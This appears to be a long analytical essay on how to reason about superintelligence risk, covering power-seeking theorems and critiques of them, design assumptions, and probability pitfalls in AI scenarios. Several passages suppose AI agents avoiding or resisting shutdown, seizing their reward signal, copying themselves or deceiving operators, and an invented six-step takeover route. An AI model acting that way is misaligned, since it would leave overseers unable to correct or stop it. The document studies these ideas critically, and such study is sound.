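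Suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent is switched off, it stays in the same state forever. *V* is then *R*/(1 − γ), and *V* − *R* is γ*R*/(1 − γ). The fraction at the front cancels everything except *R*, so the power of the off state is the average reward, 1/2. If the agent can instead move at once to either of two states and stay there, it will pick the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With *n* such states, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so more options always mean more power by this definition.

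The result about shutdown comes from counting the ways rewards can be assigned. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can end up in one of three permanent states: off, in room A or in room B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With a thousand possible end states, being off would be best in only one assignment in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version and illustrate it with Pac-Man. If the rules of the game stay the same but the rewards are shuffled, the agent tends to avoid dying immediately, because being killed leads to one final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities.

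They did not prove that such an agent would take power away from people. They conjecture that agents which care about the distant future tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they don't yet understand formally when this would happen. Although their results cover only agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complex environments, they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They concede in a footnote that some ways of assigning the rewards might be more likely than others.

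### Dreamland

Thorstad's objection about premises follows from these limits. The theorems concern agents that keep their options open. An agent that wanted to save the whales, for example, would try to put itself in a good position to save them. But the catastrophe would require agents that want more power than is compatible with human control.

He then challenges the counting by replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. Once inside, the agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. The theorems now imply that most reward assignments favour entering Dreamland.

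In the example with three end states, being off was best in a third of the assignments. If we divide the off state into ten Dreamland states, there are twelve end states, and the highest reward is in one of the Dreamland states in ten out of twelve assignments. An agent in Dreamland is no more dangerous to people than one that is switched off. The result reversed because we divided one outcome into ten.

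Defenders of the theorems could accept the result, in which case engineers could easily make the machine safe by giving it a Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it undermines the original argument too. If ten similar states should count as one, then we can learn little from the number of states that remain when the agent stays on until we know which differences it cares about.

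Thorstad also objects that an agent that wants to shut down need not be a lucky accident, even though most ways of shuffling its rewards would have made it want something else. For comparison, he prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Those two values could be swapped on paper, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped version. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have done would create more bad arrangements without making him more likely to have one. His upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and engineers who train a machine don't assign its values at random either.

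This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about trained machines directly from the theorems. It doesn't show that training will work well enough. To argue that, Thorstad relies on present systems. He accepts that simple trained agents have learned wrong goals, such as collecting keys when they should have been opening chests, but he expects systems that have learned from huge amounts of text to do better. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can produce the right objection, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do if it controlled a laboratory for a year, and even weaker evidence about other kinds of machine.

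Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), complains that theorists imagine a machine wise enough to defeat humanity but describe its mind with a form of learning too simple to explain human thought. It also argues that theorists must justify their assumption that such a machine would fail to understand or care about morality. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't supply that justification, because it is only the claim that a superintelligence could have a terrible goal and doesn't address how likely engineers are to produce one.

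### Choosing desires at random

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires would be drawn at random from all possible desires. He imagines an agent called Sia and assigns a number to each complete way the world could turn out, showing how much she would like it. He picks these numbers at random, using a method that favors no outcome over another. He then asks what Sia would do if she were perfectly rational.

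Between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In Gallow's model, the value she places on an action is the average of how much she likes its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If her liking for each outcome varies independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the standard deviation of that average is

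σ × √(Σ *P*(*W*)²)

where *P*(*W*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *W*. An action that is certain to produce one outcome has a standard deviation of σ. An action that could produce any of four outcomes with equal probability has a standard deviation of only σ/2, because good and bad outcomes tend to cancel out. The certain action is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three actions, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

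He finds two other biases, one towards keeping the machine's present desires and one towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. Surviving might even leave more to chance, since the world is harder to predict with a new and disruptive machine in it. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

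Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues partly because their models allow different desires. In Turner's model, rewards belong to states, so the agent doesn't care how it reached them. In Gallow's model, Sia can also care about how she gets there. If she loves calculating the digits of π, she may not want to stop in order to turn people into computer parts, even if this would give her more digits later. Gallow's model covers more of what an agent could want, but it samples from all possible desires, including many that no engineer would try to produce.

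Thorstad sums up the lesson as "nothing from nothing", meaning that we can predict almost nothing about a machine's behaviour if we assume almost nothing about its goals or training. Scenario writers can still use instrumental convergence to question a particular story, by asking whether the machine's goal would be easier to achieve if nobody could switch it off, and which other goals might stop it from resisting shutdown. To answer these questions, they need to assume something about how people built the machine.

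### Assuming that future machines resemble present ones

Existing machines are an obvious source of assumptions about a machine whose design is unknown. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered "prosaic" artificial general intelligence, which people would build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They might, for example, train larger neural networks with methods similar to those they already have. Christiano argued that this was plausible, though he didn't claim it would happen. He also argued that nobody knew how to give such a system the goals its makers intended, and that building it would not necessarily teach them how.

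The prosaic assumption, that advanced machines will be of the same type as current ones, is an answer to people who would rather wait until they know what those machines look like. If it is right, they already know roughly and can start work. Researchers can also run experiments on smaller systems of the same type, which gives claims about the future some grounding. The assumption offers little help if the decisive machine depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

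In *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of essays, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that a larger version of the same system can behave in new ways, even if nobody has a new idea. A small amount of uranium is fairly inert, but enough of it packed together starts a nuclear chain reaction. Similarly, as language models grew, they became able to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them specifically to do so.

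Steinhardt therefore didn't want to rely on present systems alone. He contrasted an engineering approach, which starts from experiments on existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. He thought most machine-learning researchers underrate thought experiments, while people who favour the philosophical approach underrate experimental evidence. He suggested using several reference points for a future system, including present machines, humans, and an imaginary agent that is extremely good at pursuing a goal.

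In this approach, researchers use AIXI and the power-seeking theorems only to identify behaviour to look for, such as tampering with a reward signal, and then check whether real systems show any sign of it. If the systems don't, researchers still have to ask whether a larger one might. This is a sensible way to choose what to study, but Steinhardt offers no formula for how far to trust each reference point when they disagree.

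### Planning for a machine that works like a brain

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks many researchers are preparing for the wrong kind of machine. In *Foom & Doom*, a two-part essay from 2025, he argues that language models will not lead to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a learning method nobody has worked out yet, similar to the one he believes the human cortex uses. He cites the brain as evidence that such a method exists, since humans invented science and built an industrial economy without copying them from anyone.

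Byrnes thinks this method might need surprisingly little computing power. If so, a small group could go from an unimpressive program to a superintelligent one in a short time, and might not need the large data centres that would reveal a language-model project. He also expects a brain-like machine to learn mainly by trying things and being rewarded, whereas a language model picks up much of its behaviour by imitating human writing. The machine's motives would therefore depend heavily on how its makers define the reward, and the fact that language models usually behave decently would be little reason to expect the same of it.

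A brain-like machine that learns from reward and plans far ahead is closer to AIXI than a program that predicts text is, so the argument about AIXI seizing its reward signal might apply to it more directly. A safety method tested only on language models might fail on such a machine.

Because Byrnes names a design, neuroscientists can dispute his account of the cortex, and engineers can dispute how much computing power his method would need. But his design rests on an uncertain theory of the brain, and he cannot test his safety proposals on the machine they are meant for. Christiano's assumption allows far more experiments. If language models come to do everything that Byrnes expects only a brain-like machine to do, his forecast will be wrong, but his claims about how such a machine would behave could still be right.

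People can work on both kinds of machine. How they should divide their effort depends on how probable each design is, how much useful work they can do on it now, and how bad the result would be if nobody had prepared for it.

### Are the terms too vague?

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher, argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that nobody can predict the arrival, risks or benefits of superintelligence without a precise and comprehensive definition of intelligence, and that no such definition exists. Without one, people cannot measure how intelligent a machine is or say when it has passed a given level. He concludes that most speculation about AI is unsound and should not guide policy.

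If intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, whether that defeats an argument depends on how the argument uses the word. Readers learn almost nothing from the claim that a machine "became a thousand times more intelligent." Good's intelligence explosion also depends on something like a scale, because each machine has to be better than the one that designed it. If "better" means something different at each step, the improvements may stop. The first machine might design faster chips but be no better than its makers at inventing learning methods, and its successor would then have the same weakness.

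Other arguments don't need a definition of intelligence. AIXI is a formula, and Turner and colleagues prove their theorems about agents that collect the most reward. Denain and Ho describe machines that are at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Virtually all" is vague, but for a particular project, such as designing a vaccine in a month, an author can instead list the tasks and ask who or what would do each one.

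Grba's objection is stronger against some of the other words in these arguments. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. It might mean raising the probability of success or fitting the goal in some other way, and an argument may work on one reading and fail on the other. The meaning of "power" also varies. In Turner's theorems it means being able to achieve a range of goals, but in a story about machines taking over it means control over people. A reader who misses the change may think someone has proved that the first kind of power leads to the second.

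Precise definitions therefore don't guarantee that an argument applies to real machines. The power-seeking theorems are exact, but people still disagree about whether they describe any machine that anyone will build. Grba is right that unclear terms can hide a gap between an argument and real machines. But he goes too far in concluding that the lack of a definition undermines most speculation, because we can check whether each argument uses the undefined term at all.

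Grba also objects that a program designed to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to come up with the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require that, because he thinks the machine would seek control as a means to the goal it already has, just as someone might seek a driving licence without valuing it for its own sake. Critics have better grounds for asking, as Gallow does, whether the benefits of control to the machine would outweigh the drawbacks.

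### Changing the assumed design

An author can test a conclusion by writing down the design it assumes, changing one part, and seeing whether it still follows.

| Conclusion | What it assumes | Change | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AIXI-like agent seizes its reward signal | It maximises a signal from outside and plans far ahead | It runs on different hardware | Yes, if it can still reach the source of the signal |
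| An AIXI-like agent seizes its reward signal | It maximises a signal from outside and plans far ahead | It judges outcomes by its own model of the world | No, under Hibbard's conditions |
| Most goals favour avoiding shutdown | Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally | The off state becomes many harmless states | No, the count can reverse |
| A billion expert-level machines could build a certain device | They match top experts at the work involved | The machines are smarter | Yes, if they are as numerous, fast and well equipped, and try to build it |
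| A superintelligence behaves as decently as today's language models | It learns much of its behaviour from human text | It learns mainly from reward, like Byrnes's machine | Unknown |

The same test works on a single sentence of a story, such as "the machine copied itself to other computers so that nobody could switch it off". The author assumes that the machine is software that ordinary computers can run, that its goal extends beyond shutdown, and that none of its values would lead it to accept being switched off. If the machine needs a rare kind of chip, it can't copy itself widely, but it might still resist shutdown by deceiving its operators. If its only goal is to finish a calculation within the hour, it has no reason to resist after that. If it values people's authority to stop it, it may not resist at all. Since the copying depends on the hardware and the resistance on the goals,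 an author who wants the story to apply to many designs should keep the resistance and treat copying as one example of how it might happen.

The author should choose changes that seem likely to overturn the conclusion, or ask a critic to choose them. Changing the brand of chip would be too easy a test. The most useful changes are to what the machine values, how it learned, what it can reach, and how far ahead it plans.

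A conclusion that holds however the scenario is changed may be true only because of how the author defined the words. Gallow notes that if "power" means the ability to pursue your aims effectively and without cost, then power is useful to every agent by definition. He says birthday candles that cost nothing are useful in the same sense, but this doesn't show that superintelligent machines will collect them.

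## Keeping the possible from being read as the probable

Most conclusions about a machine of unknown design are conditional. The argument that AIXI would seize its reward signal, for example, holds only if the machine is built to maximise a signal from outside. A reader who forgets that condition turns a claim about one kind of machine into a prediction about superintelligent machines in general. Authors make the same mistake in their own scenarios, sometimes within a single sentence.

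### How the "if" drops out

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) wrote about the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Ethicists were debating whether people would have a right to technologies that made them immortal, and what would happen to privacy once machines could read minds. He noticed that their sentences began with a technology that might be possible and ended with a consequence that demanded immediate attention, by which point readers had stopped asking whether the technology would arrive. He called this the "if and then" syndrome.

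Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. He accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts today that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder, however remote success may be. People can accept the original sentence without expecting the research to succeed, but the shortened version implies that they have an obligation now, so it needs an argument that success is reasonably likely.

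Nordmann describes several ways writers lose the "if". Some rely on the existence of a debate. A 2006 *Guardian* article described a future of routine brain implants as anything but far-fetched because it was the most conservative scenario under discussion, which shows only that the other scenarios were wilder. Similarly, a story in which superintelligence arrives in ten years can sound cautious beside one in which it arrives in two, even if neither author has given a reason to expect it.

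Others extend a trend. In 2002, totally paralysed patients could use their brain signals to send a computer 2 bits of information a minute. Four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to a workshop's draft minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. But two measurements are compatible with almost any date, depending on the kind of growth assumed. Speech at 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word, would need about 6,000 bits a minute at eight bits a letter. Patients would reach that in under seven years if the rate multiplied by twenty every four years, but would need more than six centuries if it rose by 38 bits a minute every four years.

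In 2023, two research teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, so the workshop's hope was premature but not foolish. Nordmann's deeper objection was that spelling out words by concentrating was not an early stage of reading thoughts, so there was no trend towards mind reading to extend. The newer implants don't refute this, because they pick up attempts to speak.

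Writers can also make a new technology look like a continuation of older ones. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan counted agriculture, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature, which makes radical enhancement sound like another step in the same direction. Nordmann answers that plumbing makes the world easier for people with ordinary bodies but doesn't change those bodies. Presenting superintelligence as the next step after the pocket calculator may likewise hide the need for a discovery that nobody has made.

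Nordmann's last example is Bostrom's 2006 claim that assuming artificial intelligence to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of going from "we aren't certain" to "both are equally likely". This is a little unfair, since Bostrom asked readers only to consider the possibility, and people can consider something they give a 5% chance. But Nordmann is right that readers can't tell how probable something is from the fact that nobody can rule it out, since that is true of a great many things.

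He also distinguishes physical possibility, or what the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, or what people can build. The argument from the human brain shows only that superintelligence is physically possible. A story in which engineers build the machine in 2031 also assumes that they can and will build it.

### Is ethical concern a scarce resource?

Nordmann also has a moral objection. He regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people waste on incredible futures. For example, while ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes act on the brain. It can relieve tremors and severe depression as soon as it is switched on, and it can also change a patient's mood. Nordmann thought this treatment needed ethicists' attention far more urgently.

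The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, they would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and abandon some of their most important projects. Like Bostrom, she thought that a very unlikely outcome can still deserve preparation if it is bad enough. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and said that people should ask where their efforts would achieve the most value.

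This answers Nordmann only in part, as an invented example shows. Suppose an hour's work on a present harm is certain to prevent one unit of suffering, and an hour's work on a remote danger would prevent 1,000 units if the danger ever arose. The hour should go to the remote danger if its probability is above one in a thousand. At one in two thousand, the hour would prevent only half a unit on average, so the present harm should come first. But if a series of vivid articles has led everyone to believe the probability is one in two hundred, the hour will seem to prevent five units. Roache's method is sound, but it needs a realistic probability, and people lose sight of that when they drop the "if". She set aside Nordmann's complaint that speculation inflates probabilities because she thought it was not a compelling case against speculation by itself, but it is a strong reason to use her method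 carefully.

In 2010, Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, took a position between them. He proposed that people stop talking of speculative nanoethics and develop an "explorative philosophy" of nanotechnology. He thought people could use distant futures to clarify concepts and prepare questions, but should examine how much anyone knows about each future before basing advice on it.

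Nordmann can accept much of this. He does not object to philosophers imagining a demon that deceives them about everything they see, because they can learn from the demon without believing in it. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, distinguishes between branches of ethics. Someone testing a general moral principle may use an extreme example if the principle is supposed to hold in extreme circumstances, though that also needs justification. Hansson finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics, and thinks they can do harm there by diverting attention from urgent issues. Johnson and Romanis (2023), however, warn in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* that applying the same standard of practical impact to all of bioethics may inappropriately restrict speculative work.

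### What survives when the subject is AI

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar (2025) applies the nanotechnology dispute to AI and rejects the claim that attention to future risks must reduce attention to present harms. He says that work on one issue may help or hinder work on another, and that only evidence can show which. He is right about public concern, which can grow, but an individual researcher's time is fixed, so Nordmann's point still holds for someone deciding what to work on this year.

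Lazar thinks ethicists should look ahead when progress is rapid, when discoveries could reach the public quickly, when the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and when people can still influence them. He says AI meets these conditions, though he accepts that the speed of deployment is contentious. He cites as a success the researchers who warned that machine-learning systems used in decisions about people would discriminate against minorities. He thinks the harm has been smaller than readers of their work might have feared because the researchers gave that warning. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much harm there would have been without the warning.

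He limits this work to what he calls the technological horizon, meaning the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within it, he wants conditional projections. For example, an author should ask what hazards would follow if an AI agent could do most office tasks in today's economy, and leave open whether any agent ever will. He thinks whether the method can apply to much more powerful systems depends on whether they resemble current ones and arrive in a world like the present one. He thinks they probably will, but says that anyone who disagrees should regard such work as neither feasible nor urgent.

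That last concession goes too far. Lazar's test works for detailed ethical advice, such as how to design a particular product. But people can learn something about reward signals from AIXI without assuming that future machines will resemble language models. The unfamiliar design makes detailed advice unreliable, but some narrower arguments still hold.

Nordmann says people can recognise reasonable extrapolations by checking, for instance, whether a vision underwrites research that somebody is already funding. In 2007, he placed human-level AI by 2050 among the incredible futures, but several companies now say that they are trying to build superintelligence, and investors pay them to do it. By his own test, people are now entitled to question that vision. Lazar similarly suggests taking a laboratory's stated aim and criticising it from within, for example by asking how citizens could keep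 control over a superintelligence that worked exactly as its makers intended. The funding shows that the aim affects the present, but not that the companies will succeed, since investors have also funded many things that never worked.

So Nordmann's point about attention is weaker for AI than it was for immortality, and his judgement about what counts as incredible has held up poorly. But his observation about sentences is still right. Lazar says conditional projections cannot plausibly contribute to hype. He would be right if readers always kept the condition in mind, but experiments suggest they often don't.

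### What imagining an event does to its probability

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters from industry, universities and research institutes at a conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983.

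An invasion and a break in relations together can't be more probable than a break alone, because relations could also break without an invasion. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the two together and only 0.14% for the break alone. The added detail more than tripled the estimate, even though it made the event less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman called this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. They thought the invasion gave people a believable cause for a break that was otherwise hard to imagine.

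Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment shows what happens when different people read different texts, as they usually do with scenarios. The two groups in Istanbul were in much the same position as one person who reads "machines will escape human control" and another who reads a story in which they escape after a trade war and a rushed product launch.

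People do better when they count cases. In another test from the same article, participants estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When the researchers instead asked how many out of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made that mistake. An author can use the same method by asking readers to picture 100 possible futures, then estimate how many have machines escaping control, and how many of those have a trade war first.

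Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who had imagined Carter's victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined Ford's. The participants had learned nothing new about the election, because the experimenter chose which victory they pictured. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a good season for a university football team. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the same danger, listing anchoring on a single story among the costs of scenario scrutiny.

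Writing several scenarios does not stop people from reading the possible as the probable. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which he asked experts to think through various ways events might unfold in Canada and Japan, and to judge how likely each was. As they broke broad outcomes into more detailed ones, they found reasons to believe in each, and their probabilities added up to more than one, even though only one of the outcomes could happen. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more prone to this error than those who relied on one big idea, apparently because they could imagine more ways for things to happen.

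Probabilities that add up to more than 1 are easy to correct. If someone gives four mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, which total 1.4, dividing each by 1.4 gives 0.21, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.29. This makes the numbers consistent with each other but not necessarily accurate. If the list leaves out the outcome that later happens, all four are too high.

These experiments concern elections, diplomacy and health, not superintelligence. There is little reason to expect people to do better on a subject where they have no experience to check their judgments against.

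### A scenario that became "business as usual"

In 2007, Nordmann praised the debate about global warming because, he said, people had first made sure that the trend was real or highly plausible, and nobody was asking for an ethics of life under water. But climate researchers themselves later treated something possible as if it were probable.

For the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, modellers prepared four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The highest was RCP8.5, in which the gases and other human influences would trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by then. It described a world with a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. The modellers gave none of the pathways a probability and said they were not forecasts.

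RCP8.5 had good uses. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model, and engineers may want to know whether a sea wall would survive a very bad case. But many researchers, journalists and officials described it as "business as usual", and so presented studies of an extreme case as showing what would happen if nobody changed course.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters challenged the label in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would need roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They put warming by the end of the century at about 3°C under current policies, compared with about 5°C under RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway that same year. They found that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions between 2005 and 2020 to within 1%, and argued that it remained useful up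 to mid-century.

Both sides can be right, because a pathway may fit the first 15 years closely and still depend on an unlikely amount of coal in the last 50. Similarly, a story about superintelligence may match events at first and still be improbable later, because the opening usually describes ordinary progress and the unfamiliar claims come afterward. Authors should also be wary of calling a story the "default" or saying that it follows "if current trends continue", because readers are likely to take either phrase as an estimate of probability, whether or not the author made one.

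### Long stories and many routes

The usual advice for someone tempted by a detailed story is to multiply its steps. Here is an invented example. A machine takes control of a country only if six things happen:

1. a laboratory builds it
2. it has harmful goals
3. its makers miss them
4. it gains access to outside computers
5. it avoids discovery for a month
6. attempts to stop it fail.

Suppose each step has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

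0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Each step is likely, but the story as a whole is not.

However, the calculation gives the probability of one route. Suppose that there are four independent routes to the same outcome, each with six steps of the same strength. The outcome fails to happen only if all four routes fail, so its probability is

1 − (1 − 0.26)⁴ ≈ 0.70.

Someone who had read only one story and multiplied the probabilities of its steps would conclude that the outcome was unlikely, when it was more likely than not. Adding steps to a story can therefore make readers too doubtful of the outcome as well as too confident in it.

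Real routes are seldom independent. If the four routes share their first three steps, the probability of completing those steps is 0.8³, or 0.51. If those steps happen, the probability that at least one of the four endings follows is 1 − (1 − 0.51)⁴, or about 0.94. The probability of the outcome is therefore 0.51 × 0.94, or about 0.48. If the routes share all six steps, there is only one route, and the probability is again 0.26. An author who claims that something could happen in many ways should say which steps those ways share.

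Dividing a story into more steps can also artificially lower its estimated probability. If the author splits each of the six steps in two and gives all twelve a probability of 0.8 out of habit, the estimate falls to 0.07, although the story hasn't changed. Each half-step would need a probability of about 0.89 to keep the original estimate.

A well-known forecast went wrong partly in this way. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won. One surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly related. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown strengths that will probably help with the fourth, so the later probabilities should have been higher than the earlier ones.

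People use this method for AI too. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

### Averaging over designs

When nobody knows a machine's design, an author can estimate how likely a claim is for each kind of design and then combine the results. Suppose the claim is that the first superintelligence would need a large data centre. This matters to anyone who hopes to find it by looking for data centres. The numbers in this example are also invented.

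| Design | Probability that the first superintelligence has it | Probability that the claim holds for it |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as current systems | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A known alternative | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Something nobody has thought of | 0.3 | Anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 |

The total probability of the claim is the average of the right-hand column, weighted by the middle one. If *x* is the unknown value in the last row,

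0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × *x* = 0.46 + 0.3*x*.

When *x* is 0.1, the total is 0.49, and when *x* is 0.9, it is 0.73. The unknown design widens the estimate, but the claim is still useful because the author has something to say about designs that carry 70% of the weight. An author who left out the last row and rescaled the other two would report 0.66, which looks more precise but hides the main source of doubt.

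The width of the range is the weight on the unknown design multiplied by the uncertainty about it, here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A reader who thinks a completely new design much more likely might give it 0.6, current systems 0.25 and the known alternative 0.15. The range would then run from 0.33 to 0.81, which is too wide to settle most decisions. Byrnes expects a new kind of brain-like machine, while others expect larger language models, and much of their disagreement is about the numbers they would put in the middle column.

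A range this wide may still be enough to decide what to do. If inspectors would pay for a detection system whenever the claim is more than 40% likely, they should pay for it at any value in the original range. If they require 60%, they need to learn more about the unknown design or admit that they are guessing.

All of these figures are conditional on somebody building a superintelligence. If the reader thinks the probability of that happening by some date is 0.3, the probability that somebody builds one by then and that it needs a large data centre is between 0.15 and 0.22. Quoting 0.49 to 0.73 as the chance of seeing such a machine would ignore the condition, which is the error Nordmann describes.

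### Joining stories to numbers

The conjunction fallacy is a reason to keep storytelling separate from estimation. But if nobody writes stories, analysts may assign probabilities only to events they have already seen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using both, with one group of people writing the stories and another estimating the probabilities.

Carpenter and colleagues take their model from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme makes insurers estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning and the wind spreads contamination to the north-east. The insurers had to estimate the resulting claims for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, but not how likely the attack was. Carpenter and colleagues would apply the method to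 advanced AI and also ask how likely each scenario is.

They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. The procedure has these steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
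3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have already happened.
4. It publishes the story and the revised estimate, then writes another story.

Each round should move a catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one. If underwriters expect a type of event λ times a year, with an average loss of ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year. An analyst who relies on history and has a probability π of thinking of the event will, on average, miss (1 − π)λξ a year.

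Suppose underwriters expect an event once in 200 years and put the loss at $40 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of the event would, on average, leave out $150 million of that expected loss. Losses would also be very uneven, with none in most years. If the event always cost exactly $40 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would be about $2.8 billion, 14 times the average.

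This result assumes that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's bias against the underwriters' figures because they have no true figure to compare it with. Suppose the event happens once in 2,000 years, so the true expected loss is $20 million a year. The underwriters estimate $200 million, and the analyst counts a quarter of that, or $50 million. The analyst is much closer to the truth, but by the formula still underestimates the loss by $150 million.

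Carpenter and colleagues consider underwriters who are too anxious and find that false alarms are more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance a bad one. They hope that underwriters who did not write a frightening story will usually be sober enough to give it a frequency close to zero. This is a good reason to have someone other than the author estimate the probability. But Carroll's participants were not writing for publication and did not stand to gain from the victories they imagined, and imagining them still affected their judgement. Underwriters also have to imagine the story, so a sensible precaution would be to ask them for the probability of the broad outcome before they read it.

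Carpenter and colleagues note that it matters which details of a story the underwriters' estimates depend on. A bomb at that exact corner on that exact morning has a probability of almost zero, while a similar attack in some American city is far more likely. If underwriters price the exact story, their figure will greatly understate the danger. If they price a broad class of attacks, the agency must make sure that no two stories cover the same events, or it will count the same losses twice.

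The method's inventors acknowledge other limits. Without a real catastrophe, nobody can check the estimates. Authors may choose dramatic events, or events similar to ones they already know, and miss others. The model treats events as independent, although a newly discovered software weakness might lead to several attacks in a row. Analysts who have worked through many stories may become overconfident about catastrophes nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues present no trial of the full procedure on AI, so its value is still a matter of argument.

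### When to leave the number out

Carpenter and colleagues accept that probabilities lose much of their meaning when people cannot list the possible outcomes. A probability of 0.2 means very little if nobody knows what outcomes make up the other 0.8. An author can sometimes deal with this by reserving a share of the probability for "something else", as in the example with the unknown design. If that share is most of the total, the remaining numbers are probably not worth publishing.

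Climate researchers argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios long before the dispute over RCP8.5. In 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider complained that an earlier set of emissions scenarios came without probabilities. He thought that users would make up their own, and would do it worse than the experts. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, so nobody could estimate their probability as they might for a natural process. The way people later used RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction about users, but it doesn't show that the experts' probabilities would have been any good.

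A scenario is better without a probability when its author would choose a number only to satisfy readers, or when its purpose doesn't require one. The story that showed the AI Futures Project how much a pause would depend on verification technology didn't need a probability to do so. Scenarios are also better without one when the outcome depends on what readers decide. A forecast of whether the government will do nothing doesn't help a minister who asks what would happen if it did nothing. But readers who have to divide a budget between dangers would have to guess the probabilities if they were given none, so an honest range is more useful to them.

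Authors can sometimes avoid estimating a scenario's probability by calculating how high it would have to be to justify a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss if the scenario happened. It breaks even at a probability of $10 million divided by $10 billion, or one in a thousand. Readers then only need to decide whether the scenario is more likely than that. Some will still be unable to say, but many who can't choose between 2% and 10% will be confident that the probability is above 0.1%.

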